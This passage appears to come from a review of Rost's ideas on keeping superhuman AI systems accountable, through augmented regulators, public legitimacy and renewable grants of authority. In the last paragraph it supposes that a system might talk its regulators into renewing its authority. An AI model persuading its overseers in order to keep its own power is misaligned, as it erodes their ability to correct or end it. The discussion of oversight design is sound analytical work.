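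He doesn't discuss the obvious remedy of augmenting regulators with strong AI tools. They could then read far more of a system's records, test it in more situations and ask for explanations at a level they could follow. That would help a lot where a system is merely opaque, meaning that people lack the tools to see how it works. Rost distinguishes this from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. In that case, regulators would have to trust a second machine's assessment of the first. Their office might nominally match the system's ability, but somebody would have to oversee the second machine too.

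If augmentation went further and the regulators could follow the system's reasoning, the public still couldn't. Citizens would have to trust a small group of enhanced officials whose reasons they couldn't assess, so the comparability problem would now be between the officials and everyone else. Augmented regulators could restore accountability, since someone could again judge the machine's work, but not legitimacy, which requires reasons that ordinary citizens can follow. Enhancing everyone would avoid this problem, but it would take far longer and would have to reach people who don't want it.

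The periodic renewal in Rost's imaginary case may be more practical, because it requires less of the overseers. Roman dictators held office for no more than six months, and their power ended without anyone having to prove that they had abused it. If a system's authority expired in the same way, regulators who couldn't follow its reasoning could decline to renew it. However, the system might talk them into renewing it. AI has already out-argued champion debaters in short written conversations, so the regulators would do well to decide without consulting the system.
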